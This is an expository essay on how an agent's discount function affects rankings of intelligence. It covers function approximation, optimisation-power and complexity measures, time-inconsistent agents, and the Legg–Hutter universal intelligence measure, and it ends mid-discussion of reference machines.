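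Comparing the agents only after they have settled down doesn't always remove the problem. Hutter uses the reward sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … to show that a geometrically discounted value need not approach a limit as the starting cycle moves later. Suppose a second agent earns 0, 1, 0, 1, …. At γ = 0.95, whichever agent is about to earn 1 has a value of 0.513, and the other has 0.487. The first agent therefore ranks higher when the starting cycle is odd and the second when it is even, for as long as they run.

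Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) build a broader argument on this kind of dependence in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. Their argument applies only to continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets, which do not break up into separate episodes. In these tasks, a policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. This definition gives only a partial order rather than a single score for each policy, so two policies can't be ranked if each has the higher value in some states.

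This causes no problem if the agent can use any policy, because some policy is then best in every state. In the MDP version of the running example with γ = 0.99, an agent following that policy collects 0.9 at the start. If it were already exploring, it would turn back with more than 13 exploration steps left and continue with 13 or fewer.

The difficulty arises with function approximation, which replaces a full table of states and actions with a compact formula. Large problems need it, but the formula usually can't represent every policy. Suppose an agent can't tell the states apart and must either always collect 0.9 or always press on. Always collecting 0.9 is better at the start, but always pressing on is better near the end of the exploration, so there is no "best representable policy". Naik and colleagues conclude that discounting is incompatible with function approximation in continuing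 tasks.

The same gap matters for comparing the intelligence of two agents, since neither need be the best possible policy. An evaluator can close it by averaging the values over states, with a weight for each state, but the weights then influence the ranking. Naik and colleagues consider three ways of setting them:

- Giving all the weight to the starting states puts too much emphasis on the beginning of a long life, in their view, as the agent may never return to those states.
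- An arbitrary set of weights in effect tests the agent on a different problem, with other starting states, and someone has to tell the agent which states count.
- Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run removes the dependence on a starting point, but it removes γ as well.

γ drops out if scoring starts at a random moment in an agent's settled behaviour. The expected reward is then the same in every scored cycle, and a weighted average of equal numbers is that number whatever the weights. In the alternating example, each agent scores 0.513 from half of the starting points and 0.487 from the other half, which averages to 0.5. The expected score equals the long-run average reward per cycle for any discount function whose weights have a finite total. The exploring agent therefore scores 1.0 and the steady agent 0.9 at every γ, because the exploring agent's 80 poor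 cycles don't affect an average over infinitely many cycles.

Naik and colleagues recommend this average for continuing tasks. Their objection to starting states is weaker when the evaluator wants to compare how agents learn. A test that starts both agents without experience measures their early mistakes, which the evaluator may have good reason to count. The evaluator then gets a single score for each agent, but only after specifying a discount function and a starting point.

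### Averaging over many environments

Intelligence is supposed to show in a wide range of environments, but averaging over many environments need not remove these reversals. Averaging over environments and weighting over time are both weighted sums, so doing them in either order gives the same result.

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the weights that the evaluator gives to the environments, adding up to 1. For each cycle k, let R_k be an agent's expected reward in that cycle, averaged over all the environments with these weights. The agent's overall score is then

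p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + w₃R₃ + …,

where V₁, V₂ and so on are its values in the separate environments. The right-hand side is the value of a single series of rewards. However many environments there are, comparing two agents comes down to comparing two series, which can reverse just as they do in one environment.

Suppose, for example, that exploration takes 20 cycles in one environment and 140 in another, and that the two environments have equal weight. On average, the exploring agent earns 0.2 per cycle for the first 20 cycles, 0.6 for the next 120 and 1.0 after that. It still overtakes the steady agent, but at a horizon of about 576 cycles, compared with 600 when exploration always takes 80.

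Averaging across environments can even create reversals. Suppose agent A earns 0.2, 0 and 0.5 in one environment, where B earns nothing, and B earns 0, 0.65 and 0 in another, where A earns nothing. For every γ above 0, A is better in the first environment and B is better in the second, so neither ranking reverses. If the environments have equal weight, the difference between the average scores is half the polynomial from before, so the overall ranking reverses at γ = 0.5 and again at γ = 0.8.

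Averaging sometimes removes a reversal. If the first of these environments has a weight of 51% instead of 50%, A wins at every γ. There is also no reversal if one agent's average cumulative reward never falls behind the other's, at least for evaluators who never give later rewards more weight than earlier ones. But adding more environments doesn't make a reversal likely to disappear if the agents differ in the same way in most of them. An agent that explores will tend to earn less early and more later wherever there is something to learn, so its early losses and later gains both add up across environments.

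## Scoring each agent by its own discounting

Even after averaging over environments, the ranking depends on the evaluator's discount function. The evaluator could instead score each agent by the agent's own discount function. This fits the idea that intelligence is the ability to make good decisions, because decision theory judges a choice by the goals of whoever makes it. A patient evaluator who penalizes an impatient agent for taking an early reward may only be objecting to what the agent wants.

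Suppose an environment offers a single choice between two plans, in the first cycle. The early plan gives a reward of 0.9 per cycle for ten cycles and 0.1 per cycle after that. The late plan gives 0.1 per cycle for ten cycles and 0.9 after that. The early plan is worth 0.81 and the late plan 0.19 with γ = 0.8, but with γ = 0.99 they are worth 0.18 and 0.82. If an agent with γ = 0.8 picks the early plan and an agent with γ = 0.99 picks the late one, each makes the best choice by its own weights and the worst choice by the other's.

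When each agent is scored by its own weights, the impatient agent gets 0.81 and the patient agent gets 0.82. Neither could have done better, so it would be odd to conclude that the patient agent is slightly more intelligent. If the first stage lasts five cycles instead of ten, the impatient agent gets 0.64 and the patient agent gets 0.86. If it lasts twenty, they get 0.89 and 0.75. Both agents choose correctly in all three cases, so the gap comes from the environment.

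### Scores without a common unit

The scores are also hard to compare because a utility function's scale and zero point are arbitrary. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of ways to measure how strongly a system steers towards its goals, recalls a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose choices between gambles satisfy a few weak conditions acts as if it maximises the expected value of some function U. Any function aU + b, with a positive, describes the same choices equally well. For this reason, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, rejects average utility as a measure of intelligence. It works for comparing one system with itself on different occasions, if the utility function stays fixed, but not for comparing two systems with different utility functions.

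Discount functions can be rescaled in the same way. The scores of 0.81 and 0.82 assume that each agent's weights add up to 1. An equally common convention gives the current cycle a weight of 1. The weights then add up to 5 for γ = 0.8 and to 100 for γ = 0.99, and the two scores become 4.1 and 82.4. Neither agent would choose differently, but the second score is now about twenty times the first, when before they were nearly equal.

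Making the weights add up to 1 has some merit. An agent that earns a constant reward then gets that reward as its score, whatever its γ, so 0.9 in every cycle counts as equally good for every agent. An evaluator may reasonably adopt this convention, but it doesn't follow from the agents' choices. It also doesn't remove the influence of the environment, as the example with five and twenty cycles shows.

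An evaluator might correct for the environment by comparing each agent's score with the best and worst scores it could have achieved. Suppose agent S gives most weight to a few early cycles, in which no policy can change much. By its own weights it scores 0.60, where the worst possible score is 0.58 and the best is 0.64. Agent L looks further ahead and scores 0.50 by its own weights, where the possible scores range from 0 to 0.80.

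| Method | Agent S | Agent L | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.60 | 0.50 | S |
| Shortfall from the best score | 0.04 | 0.30 | S |
| Share of the best score | 94% | 62.5% | S |
| Position between worst and best | 33% | 62.5% | L |

The share of the best score depends on where zero is. Subtracting 0.58 from every score that S could get changes none of its choices, but lowers its share from 94% to 33%. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change the position between worst and best, because the worst, actual and best scores all move together. This position is also the chance of the best result in a gamble between the best and worst results that the agent would find exactly as good as its actual result. That chance is one in three for S and five in eight for L.

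But the worst possible score can depend on options that no agent would ever take. Suppose someone adds a lever to the environment that ends all rewards from the first cycle on. Neither agent pulls it. L's worst score was already 0, so L stays at 62.5%. S's worst score drops from 0.58 to 0, which raises its position from 33% to 94%, above L. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a similar defect in a measure that counts utility from the worst outcome upwards. Adding an outcome with a hugely negative utility and no chance of happening can make that measure arbitrarily low.

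Replacing the worst policy with an ordinary baseline doesn't settle which agent ranks higher either, because the ranking can depend on the baseline. Suppose random play scores 0.59 by S's weights and 0.40 by L's. S has then covered 20% of the distance from the baseline to the best score, and L has covered 25%. If the baseline is instead an agent that does nothing, and it scores 0.59 by S's weights and 0.45 by L's, S has still covered 20% but L has covered only 14%.

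These ratios also don't account for difficulty. An agent that wants only the nearest reward, and can get it by reaching out, scores 100% on all of them, while an agent that does a hard task with a distant payoff better than anyone has before may score 60%.

### Comparing satisfaction between people

Economists have long argued over the same obstacle to comparing people's satisfactions. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. People make such judgements all the time, but Lionel Robbins denied in 1932 that they had any basis. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes him as saying, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List also quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who pointed out that one mind might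 be a thousand times more sensitive than another to everything, and nobody could ever discover the difference. Multiplying all of an agent's discount weights by a thousand is likewise undetectable.

Harsanyi distinguishes comparing levels of utility, such as whether Ann is better off than Bob, from comparing differences, such as whether Ann would gain more from the ticket than Bob. Utilitarians add up people's utilities, so they need to compare differences, which requires a common unit but not a common zero. John Rawls's principle of looking after the worst-off requires comparing only levels. List makes this precise by calling a comparison meaningful only if it holds under every rescaling that leaves the utility functions equally good descriptions. If each person's function can be stretched and shifted independently of the others, no comparison of levels or differences between people is meaningful.

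Scoring an agent by its position between worst and best also resembles the "zero-one rule" for comparing people's preferences, which counts everyone's top preference as 1 and everyone's bottom preference as 0. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this rule is the only way to compare the satisfaction of preferences, and that it is unfair. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes that it is the only way. For ranking agents, the lever is a stronger objection to the rule than unfairness.

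Harsanyi thinks economists have exaggerated the difficulty. In his view, people's utility functions differ because their upbringing, genes and experience differ. If we knew the psychological laws governing how these causes work, a single "extended" utility function would give the utility of any person in any position. We know little about that function and will often misjudge it, especially for people from other cultures, but our judgements about it are still meaningful.

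This reply is less helpful for discounting agents. An evaluator may know everything about an agent that Harsanyi's psychologist would want to know, including its program, rewards and γ, but none of this determines whether its weights should add up to 1, 5 or 100. Harsanyi's estimates are of how much a person enjoys something, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum need not enjoy anything, so there may be no further fact to estimate. List would call the comparison indeterminate, not just underdetermined by the evidence.

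He argues that comparisons may still be possible in that situation if people agree to treat certain states as equally good for everyone, or to rely on some observable sign of utility. Making the weights add up to 1 is an agreement of the first kind, so the evaluator has still chosen a standard, which scoring agents by their own weights was supposed to avoid.

But comparing intelligence may require less than comparing welfare, because the evaluator needs to know only which agent is better at getting what it wants, not which is better off. Two proposals measure this in bits, without adding or subtracting the utilities of different agents.

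### How few alternatives do as well

*Measuring Optimization Power*, which Yudkowsky also published in 2008, uses only an agent's ranking of outcomes. The evaluator finds the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the one it achieved. The score is the base-two logarithm of 1 divided by this share:

optimisation power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good).

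If an agent achieves the second-best of eight outcomes, the share of outcomes at least as good is 2/8, which gives a score of 2 bits. Halving the share adds one bit. Stretching and shifting the utility function doesn't change the score, because the ranking stays the same. Yudkowsky extends the idea to plans by counting those with at least as high an expected utility as the agent's plan. The agent's discount function can then affect the score through the ranking of plans.

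Suppose an agent chooses one of four actions in each of ten cycles, where one action earns 1 and the others earn 0. The agent learns nothing along the way, so a plan is a list of ten actions, and there are about a million plans. Consider a plan that is right in the first five cycles and wrong in the last five. With equal weights, about 7.8% of plans do at least as well, because they get at least five cycles right, so this plan scores 3.7 bits. With γ = 0.4, each reward counts for more than all later rewards together, so only plans that also get the first five cycles right do as well. That is one plan in 1,024, which gives a score of 10 bits. An evaluator who scores each agent by its own weights would therefore rate the impatient agent far above the patient one for the same actions.

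The advantage disappears if both agents get everything right, because each then has the only best plan out of a million and scores 20 bits. It also disappears if an agent cares only about the first cycle, because a quarter of all plans are then perfect by its weights and it can score at most 2 bits. An agent can thus score higher when fewer plans satisfy its goal. A γ close to 0 makes an agent short-sighted but doesn't by itself make its goal easy to satisfy, because as long as γ is positive, even a reward that hardly matters to the agent breaks ties between plans.

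A task with few correct outputs can also be easy. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Toby compares two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only all ones and all zeros are correct, and success scores 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. This task is hard, while a few lines of code solve the first, but it scores lower because far more outputs succeed. Yudkowsky replies that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try random outputs and learn whether each was right, and that people find it easy because they see the short program at once. He would build the everyday notion of an impressive achievement on optimisation power instead of equating the two.

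His reply is consistent, but it makes the measure depend heavily on what would have happened without any skill. Someone has to specify the possible outcomes and how likely each is by default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default has to depend on the surroundings, and specifying it already settles most of the question of how difficult the goal is. The same commenter is reluctant to call someone very powerful for being perfectly happy in front of the television.

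The measure doesn't remove the need to weigh time either. If an agent ranks whole histories, its discount function has already produced that ranking. If it ranks only momentary states, the evaluator has to combine the results from different cycles. A ranking contains no amounts to add up, so *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* concludes that the evaluator can only pick a quantile, such as the median state or the worst one. The choice of quantile is another free parameter.

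### How complex an equally good policy must be

Vanessa Kosoy's measure, goal-directed intelligence, replaces the share of outcomes with complexity. Roughly, a policy is intelligent if it serves a simple goal so well that only a complicated policy could do the same. The score for a given goal and a given set of beliefs is

g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(goal) − C(beliefs),

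where C is complexity in bits. In the simplest version, C is the length of the shortest program that produces the thing in question. For beliefs, it is instead a measure of how far they depart from a standard starting point that favours simple environments. The evaluator tries all goals and beliefs and keeps the highest g. If the simplest policy that does as well takes 500 bits, the goal 120 and the beliefs 80, the score is 300.

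Any behaviour is optimal for an agent whose goal is to behave exactly that way. Subtracting the goal's complexity keeps g close to zero in such cases, because a full description of the goal takes about as many bits as the policy.

The description of the goal includes the discount factor, a rule for tracking the state of the world, and a rule for assigning rewards to states. A discount factor such as 0.5 or 0.999 takes only a few bits to write down, so the measure penalizes patience or impatience very little. The measure finds which policies do at least as well as the agent's under a single goal, so it never compares utilities under different discount functions. Rescaling that goal's utilities doesn't change which policies qualify. Scores are in bits of program length, a unit that is the same for all agents.

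This handles Toby's example better than Yudkowsky's measure does. A short program can output ten million identical bits, so outputting them shows very little intelligence. In the game with ten cycles and four actions, a description of the rewards has to include the list of correct actions, so a policy that merely contains this list gains nothing. An agent that always grabs the nearest reward will also usually score low, because a short rule can do as well.

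A short-sighted agent can still score high. At γ = 0, g is close to zero because only the first cycle counts, so one well-chosen action achieves everything. But at γ = 0.01, the agent can receive full credit for complicated behaviour in cycles that hardly matter to it. A policy that copies the agent for ten cycles and then acts at random loses at most 10^-20 of the value. The definition counts only policies that do at least as well as the agent, so this one is excluded. An evaluator could fix this by also counting policies that come close, but would then have to decide how close, and differences in utility would matter again.

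For goals and beliefs that a program can handle exactly, g stays near zero however clever the resulting behaviour, because "compute the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is itself a short program. The evaluator can avoid this by using beliefs that mix all computable environments, for which no program can compute the best policy exactly. Another option is to include computing time and memory in C, which requires choosing a weight for each. The choice of programming language also shifts the complexities by some constant, which hardly matters for an agent with a million bits but can reverse the order of two agents with 300 and 310 bits.

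The evaluator keeps the highest g, so the goal that produces the score may not be the one the designer gave the agent. Whether an agent's behaviour reveals its real discount function is a separate question.

### Agents without a single standard

Both measures assume that an agent has one goal throughout its life, but some agents don't. Suppose an agent gives a reward the weight 1/(1 + delay), where delay is the number of cycles until the reward arrives, and will have to choose between a reward of 0.5 in cycle 10 and one of 0.8 in cycle 12. In cycle 0, the smaller reward is worth 0.045 (0.5/11) to the agent and the larger one 0.062 (0.8/13), so it plans to wait. In cycle 10, they are worth 0.5 and 0.27 (0.8/3), so it takes the smaller one. Its preference switches between cycles 7 and 8, although it has learned nothing new.

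People do this too. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An agent is time-inconsistent if it abandons its own earlier plan just because time has passed. Its "own standard" is then ambiguous. The agent that takes 0.5 makes a mistake by its weights at cycle 0 but the right choice by its weights at cycle 10.

Geometric discounting avoids the reversal because, as *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains, the relative importance of two future periods doesn't change as the agent approaches them. With any γ, a reward in cycle 12 counts γ² times as much as an equal reward in cycle 10, whether the agent looks at them from cycle 0 or cycle 10. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind among those whose weights depend only on the delay.

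Lattimore and Hutter extend this result to agents whose weights may also depend on their age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at cycle k gives to a reward in cycle t. Their theorem states that the agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α_k such that

d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent must therefore keep its original weights for the rest of its life, except that it may multiply all the remaining weights by the same positive number. This changes only the unit, so it never affects a choice.

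This observation proves one half of the theorem. The other half uses an environment with a single decision between a reward in cycle t₁ and another in cycle t₂, where the two rewards tie by the agent's original weights. If the ratio between the two weights has changed by cycle k, the agent now strictly prefers one of the rewards. If that reward is made very slightly smaller, the agent at cycle k still prefers it, but the original weights favour the other one, so the agent would abandon its plan. To be consistent, the agent has to keep the ratio between every pair of weights, so the whole list can change only by a common factor.

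In the example with 0.5 and 0.8, the condition fails because the ratio of cycle 12's weight to cycle 10's is 11/13 seen from cycle 0 but 1/3 seen from cycle 10. The condition also implies Strotz's result. Suppose weights depend only on the delay. Two consecutive cycles at delays of 0 and 1 were at delays of 1 and 2 one cycle earlier, so the ratio between their weights must be the same in both cases. Repeating this for longer delays shows that every weight is the same multiple of the one before, which is geometric discounting.

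An agent can grow more patient and still be consistent. Quadratic discounting gives each cycle a weight that stays the same as the agent ages, so it satisfies the theorem even though the horizon keeps growing. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends this combination for artificial agents. An agent can also be inconsistent even if its horizon never changes. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), an agent that plans for a fixed lifetime is consistent, but one that always looks the same number of steps ahead is not.

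### Putting off a reward for ever

Lattimore and Hutter show how much harm this can do. In each cycle, an agent can either collect a reward and earn nothing afterwards, or wait. The reward is 1/2 in cycle 1, 2/3 in cycle 2, 3/4 in cycle 3 and so on. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to the current cycle and the next one, and none to anything later. In cycle 1 it prefers 2/3 in the next cycle to 1/2 now, so it waits. In cycle 2 it prefers 3/4 in the next cycle to 2/3 now, so it waits again. It always plans to collect in the next cycle, so it never collects and earns nothing. A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 plans at the start to collect 0.8 in cycle 4, and then does so.

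Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead discount the same way as the agent that never collects. Lattimore and Hutter think that serious trouble is rare in practice because most strategic games don't have rewards of this shape. They also prove that a slightly inconsistent agent loses only a little value. Measured by its original weights, the agent loses at most the sum of the differences between its successive lists of weights, plus the difference between the first list and the last one that matters. Rounding errors in geometric weights are therefore nearly harmless, and so is cutting off consistent weights at a large enough depth.

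### Agents that foresee their own changes

The agent that waits forever is wrong about what it will do next. An agent that knows how its weights will change can plan for those changes. Lattimore and Hutter treat such an agent as a series of players, one for each cycle. Each player chooses a single action and judges the resulting rewards by its own weights. A policy is an equilibrium if no player would want to change its own action, given what the others will do.

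In their example, the agent's weights for rewards in the first three cycles are 2, 1 and 2 in cycle 1. In cycle 2, its weights for cycles 2 and 3 are 3 and 1. The agent can take a reward of 4 in cycle 1, which is worth 8 by its first weights. Or it can take 1 and then choose in cycle 2 between an immediate 3 and 1 followed by 3 in cycle 3. By its first weights, the whole sequence is worth 5 if it chooses the immediate 3 and 9 if it chooses to wait. An agent that ignores how its weights will change would take the 1, planning to wait. In cycle 2, however, it will value the immediate 3 at 9 and waiting at 6, so it will take the 3 and end up with the sequence it first valued at 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 at the start.

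Every environment with suitably discounted rewards has at least one equilibrium policy, but it may have several with different values. In the game with rising rewards, the agent that looks two cycles ahead has exactly two, which are to collect in odd cycles or to collect in even cycles. Under the first, the player in cycle 1 takes 1/2 because the player in cycle 2 would wait, and cycle 3 is too far away to count. Under the second, the player in cycle 1 waits because the player in cycle 2 will take 2/3. The player in cycle 1 would prefer the second policy, but no single player has a reason to deviate from either.

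Economic models can have many more equilibria. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2008) models a series of governments that decide how much of a country's output to save, where each government discounts the future differently from individual citizens. The equilibria lead to an interval of possible long-run capital stocks, because successive governments can't coordinate their expectations. If the government and the citizens have the same discount rate, the interval shrinks to a single value.

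An evaluator who wants to score an inconsistent agent by its own standard must therefore choose which of its lists of weights to use, and perhaps which equilibrium to compare it with. Lattimore and Hutter regard the multiple equilibria as another reason to give agents consistent weights.

### Whether every evaluator must count inconsistency as a fault

All evaluators who give positive weight to every cycle can agree that one policy is worse than another if it earns less in some cycle and more in none. The agent that waits for ever fails this test, because it could have collected 1/2 in cycle 1 and earned no less in any later cycle. An agent that follows the best policy for one fixed list of positive weights cannot fail it, because a policy that earned more in one cycle and no less in any other would have a higher value under those weights.

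A trader can inflict a similar loss on the agent with weights 1/(1 + delay). Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 0.5 in cycle 10 and earns a little in every cycle. At cycle 0, it will pay 0.01 to exchange the ticket for one that pays 0.8 in cycle 12, since the exchange raises the ticket's discounted value by 0.016. At cycle 10, it will pay another 0.01 to change back. It then has its original ticket and has paid 0.02 in fees.

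*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* calls time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning, since the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. This describes both cases well. An agent that knew it would change back would refuse the first exchange. If wrong predictions were the only problem, an evaluator could treat inconsistency like any other false belief and ignore the changing weights.

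But foresight doesn't remove every such loss. Suppose the agent can decide at cycle 0 to lock in a reward of 0.7 in cycle 12, or keep its choice between 0.5 in cycle 10 and 0.8 in cycle 12. It knows it would take the 0.5, which is worth 0.045 to it now, so it locks in the 0.7, which is worth 0.054. Its prediction is correct and its decision is sensible, but keeping the choice open and then waiting would have earned 0.8 in the same cycle. Every evaluator who gives that cycle any weight will rank the agent below one that waits. A defender could reply that this agent could not have waited, given what it would want by cycle 10. That excuses the agent only if the evaluator regards its future preferences as part of its circumstances rather than as part of the agent.

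Changing weights don't always come from poor reasoning. Ekeland and Lazrak describe a government that adds up the discounted lifetime welfare of everyone alive or yet to be born. People drop out of the sum when they die, which makes the government's plans inconsistent over time unless its discount rate matches its citizens' or meets some other unnatural condition. The government could avoid this by continuing to count the dead, but leaving them out is a moral position rather than a mistake in reasoning.

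Many environments also contain no trap. If an agent takes 0.5 in cycle 10 instead of 0.8 in cycle 12, and has paid no fees, it behaves exactly as a consistent agent with γ = 0.7 would. An evaluator with γ = 0.7 would approve of the choice, while one with γ = 0.95 would find either agent too impatient.

An inconsistent agent can even score higher than a consistent one by a patient evaluator's standard. Suppose an agent uses hyperbolic weights with κ = 1 and the denominator raised to the power 1.01. About 95% of its weight lies more than 80 cycles ahead, so in the running example it starts exploring, and its incentive to continue grows as the exploration nears its end. An evaluator with γ = 0.999 gives it 0.94, whereas a consistent agent with γ = 0.5 stays with its steady 0.9.

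## The Legg–Hutter measure, which puts time preference into the environment

An evaluator can apply one standard to all agents instead of scoring each by its own discount weights. Legg and Hutter propose a standard with no discount function. It adds up the rewards an agent earns in every computable environment whose total reward is limited, giving simpler environments more weight. The time preference then comes from the environments, so it depends on which ones count as simple.

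### From a discount factor to a limit on total reward

Legg and Hutter reject geometric discounting because it has a fixed horizon and a free parameter. They then consider weights of 1/k², which are close to the quadratic weights and also require no choice of time scale. They find this more promising, but it is still one particular list of weights, and it puts 61% of the total on the first cycle.

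Their last step is to drop the discount function and restrict the environments instead. If an environment can never pay more than 1 in total, whatever the agent does, the sum is finite without any discounting. The value of an agent is then just its expected total reward:

V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1.

Legg and Hutter call such environments reward-summable. They say the rewards can be viewed as having the time preference "already factored in".

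The running example exceeds this limit in its second cycle, when the steady agent's total reaches 1.8. One of Legg and Hutter's examples stays within it. An agent in a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide or climb it. Resting in cycle k earns 2^(−k−4), climbing earns nothing, and sliding down in cycle k earns 2^(−k). Resting in the first two cycles earns about 0.047, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, and one that looks two cycles ahead will climb. Every reward in the playground halves with each cycle, as it would with a γ of 0.5. An agent that takes ten cycles to discover the slide will earn less than 0.001 in the rest of its life.

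A common criticism is that the limit on rewards is unrealistic, because the universe has no cap on the rewards it gives. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain a person feels on touching something hot. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, and the limit would apply to that system. They add that geometric or harmonic discounting would be a simple way to impose it. This answers the criticism, but the goal system's designer then has to choose a discount function.

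Unlike a discount function, the limit doesn't require rewards to lose value over time. A game that gives a reward of 1 when the agent first opens a lock satisfies the limit. So does the earlier game, in which the agent can collect a single reward that grows towards 1 the longer it waits. An agent that adds up its rewards without discounting them has no best policy in that earlier game, because waiting one more cycle always increases the reward slightly, but waiting forever yields nothing.

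### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable reward-summable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment.

An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward that may come next. A series of fair coin tosses is computable, because a program can give heads a probability of one half even though it can't predict the toss. Legg and Hutter leave out environments that aren't computable because no computer could run them as a test, and because most of them would have little structure for an agent to learn.

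There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which favors the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random bits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print them. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

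K measures how hard an environment is to describe, which can differ from how hard it is to do well in. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with an intricate structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Its K is high, but even an agent that does nothing is optimal there.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, determines that language. Switching to another machine increases K by at most the length of a translator, a program that lets the new machine run programs written for the old one. Even with a 20-bit translator, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of about a million.

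No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition that practical tests can only approximate. AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest Υ. In each cycle, it considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI uses the same weights as Υ if both use the same reference machine.

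### Where the time preference goes

If a game gives a reward between 0 and 1 in every cycle, we can build discounting into it by multiplying each reward by its cycle's weight under any computable discount function whose weights add up to 1. The rewritten game's rewards total at most 1, and a program can simulate it, so it is one of the environments in the sum. An agent's undiscounted total in the rewritten game equals its discounted value in the original game.

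Each game has a rewritten version for every computable discount function. The version's program consists of a program for the game, a program for the weights, and a few bits to combine them, so its weight in Υ is roughly 2^(−K(game)) × 2^(−K(weights)). For each game, Υ therefore includes an average of the agent's values under all computable discount functions, in which functions with shorter programs count for more.

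In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo points out that the limit on total reward leaves the discount function "hardwired in the environment". He says that imposing the limit is basically the same as dropping it and drawing the discount function at random from a distribution based on program length.

Legg and Hutter give no numerical example of this averaging, so here is one. Suppose the only environments are two versions of the running example, one with γ = 0.99 built in and one with γ = 0.999, and each agent behaves the same way in both. The exploring agent scores 0.558 in the first version and 0.938 in the second, while the steady agent scores 0.9 in both.

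| Weight of the 0.99 version : weight of the 0.999 version | Exploring agent | Steady agent | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Steady |
| 1 : 8 (three bits) | 0.896 | 0.900 | Steady |
| 1 : 9 | 0.9004 | 0.9000 | Exploring |
| 1 : 16 (four bits) | 0.916 | 0.900 | Exploring |

A factor of 9 corresponds to a difference of just over three bits in program length. Since programs have a whole number of bits, the exploring agent wins if the program for the 0.999 version is at least four bits shorter. In ordinary decimal notation, 0.999 takes one more digit than 0.99, so the steady agent would probably win. In a language where 0.999 is the default discount factor, the exploring agent could win. The ranking in this example therefore depends on the choice of reference machine instead of the choice of γ.

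The full measure averages over far more than two discount functions. An average of discount functions is also a discount function, so if agents behave the same way in every version of a game, Υ ranks them on that game as a single evaluator with the averaged weights would. This evaluator is more patient in the long run than one with quadratic weights. Some versions of a game give reward only in a single cycle N. Describing a number up to a million takes about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends, and each extra bit halves a version's weight, so a delay of N cycles reduces the weight by a factor of roughly N. Quadratic weights shrink by a factor of about N². The averaged weights therefore have no fixed horizon, as Legg and Hutter wanted, but the share of their total that falls in the first hundred cycles depends on the reference machine.

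Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, are more concerned about the early cycles. Postponing a large part of the total reward generally takes a longer program, so they expect most reward-summable environments to give out their rewards early. Agents would then hurry to collect the rewards before none are left. Even a very intelligent agent might score no better than a random one, because most of the reward could be gone by the time it understands the environment. Hernández-Orallo similarly says that the first actions typically matter astronomically more than the rest. Any list of weights with a finite total has most of its weight in some opening stretch, but he allows that this stretch may last dozens of cycles or millions. The exploring agent would lose in the first case and could easily win in the second.

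Agents that discount the future themselves may behave differently in different versions. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 plays the version with γ = 0.999 built in. It applies its own discounting to rewards that are already shrinking, so it acts as though γ were 0.999 × 0.99, or about 0.989. Its horizon is 91 cycles instead of 1,000, so it chooses the steady 0.9, although exploring would have earned 0.94. It scores lower on Υ than an agent that adds up rewards without further discounting.

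This makes Υ a common scale for agents with different discount functions, which we would not have if we scored each agent by its own weights. But Υ counts an agent's impatience as a mistake. Someone who considers impatience a legitimate preference will object that Υ partly measures whether the agent shares the evaluator's goals.

### How much the reference machine can change

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can completely overturn the ranking. Their version of Υ covers a slightly wider class of environments and has an explicit discount function, which can be any list of weights with a finite total.

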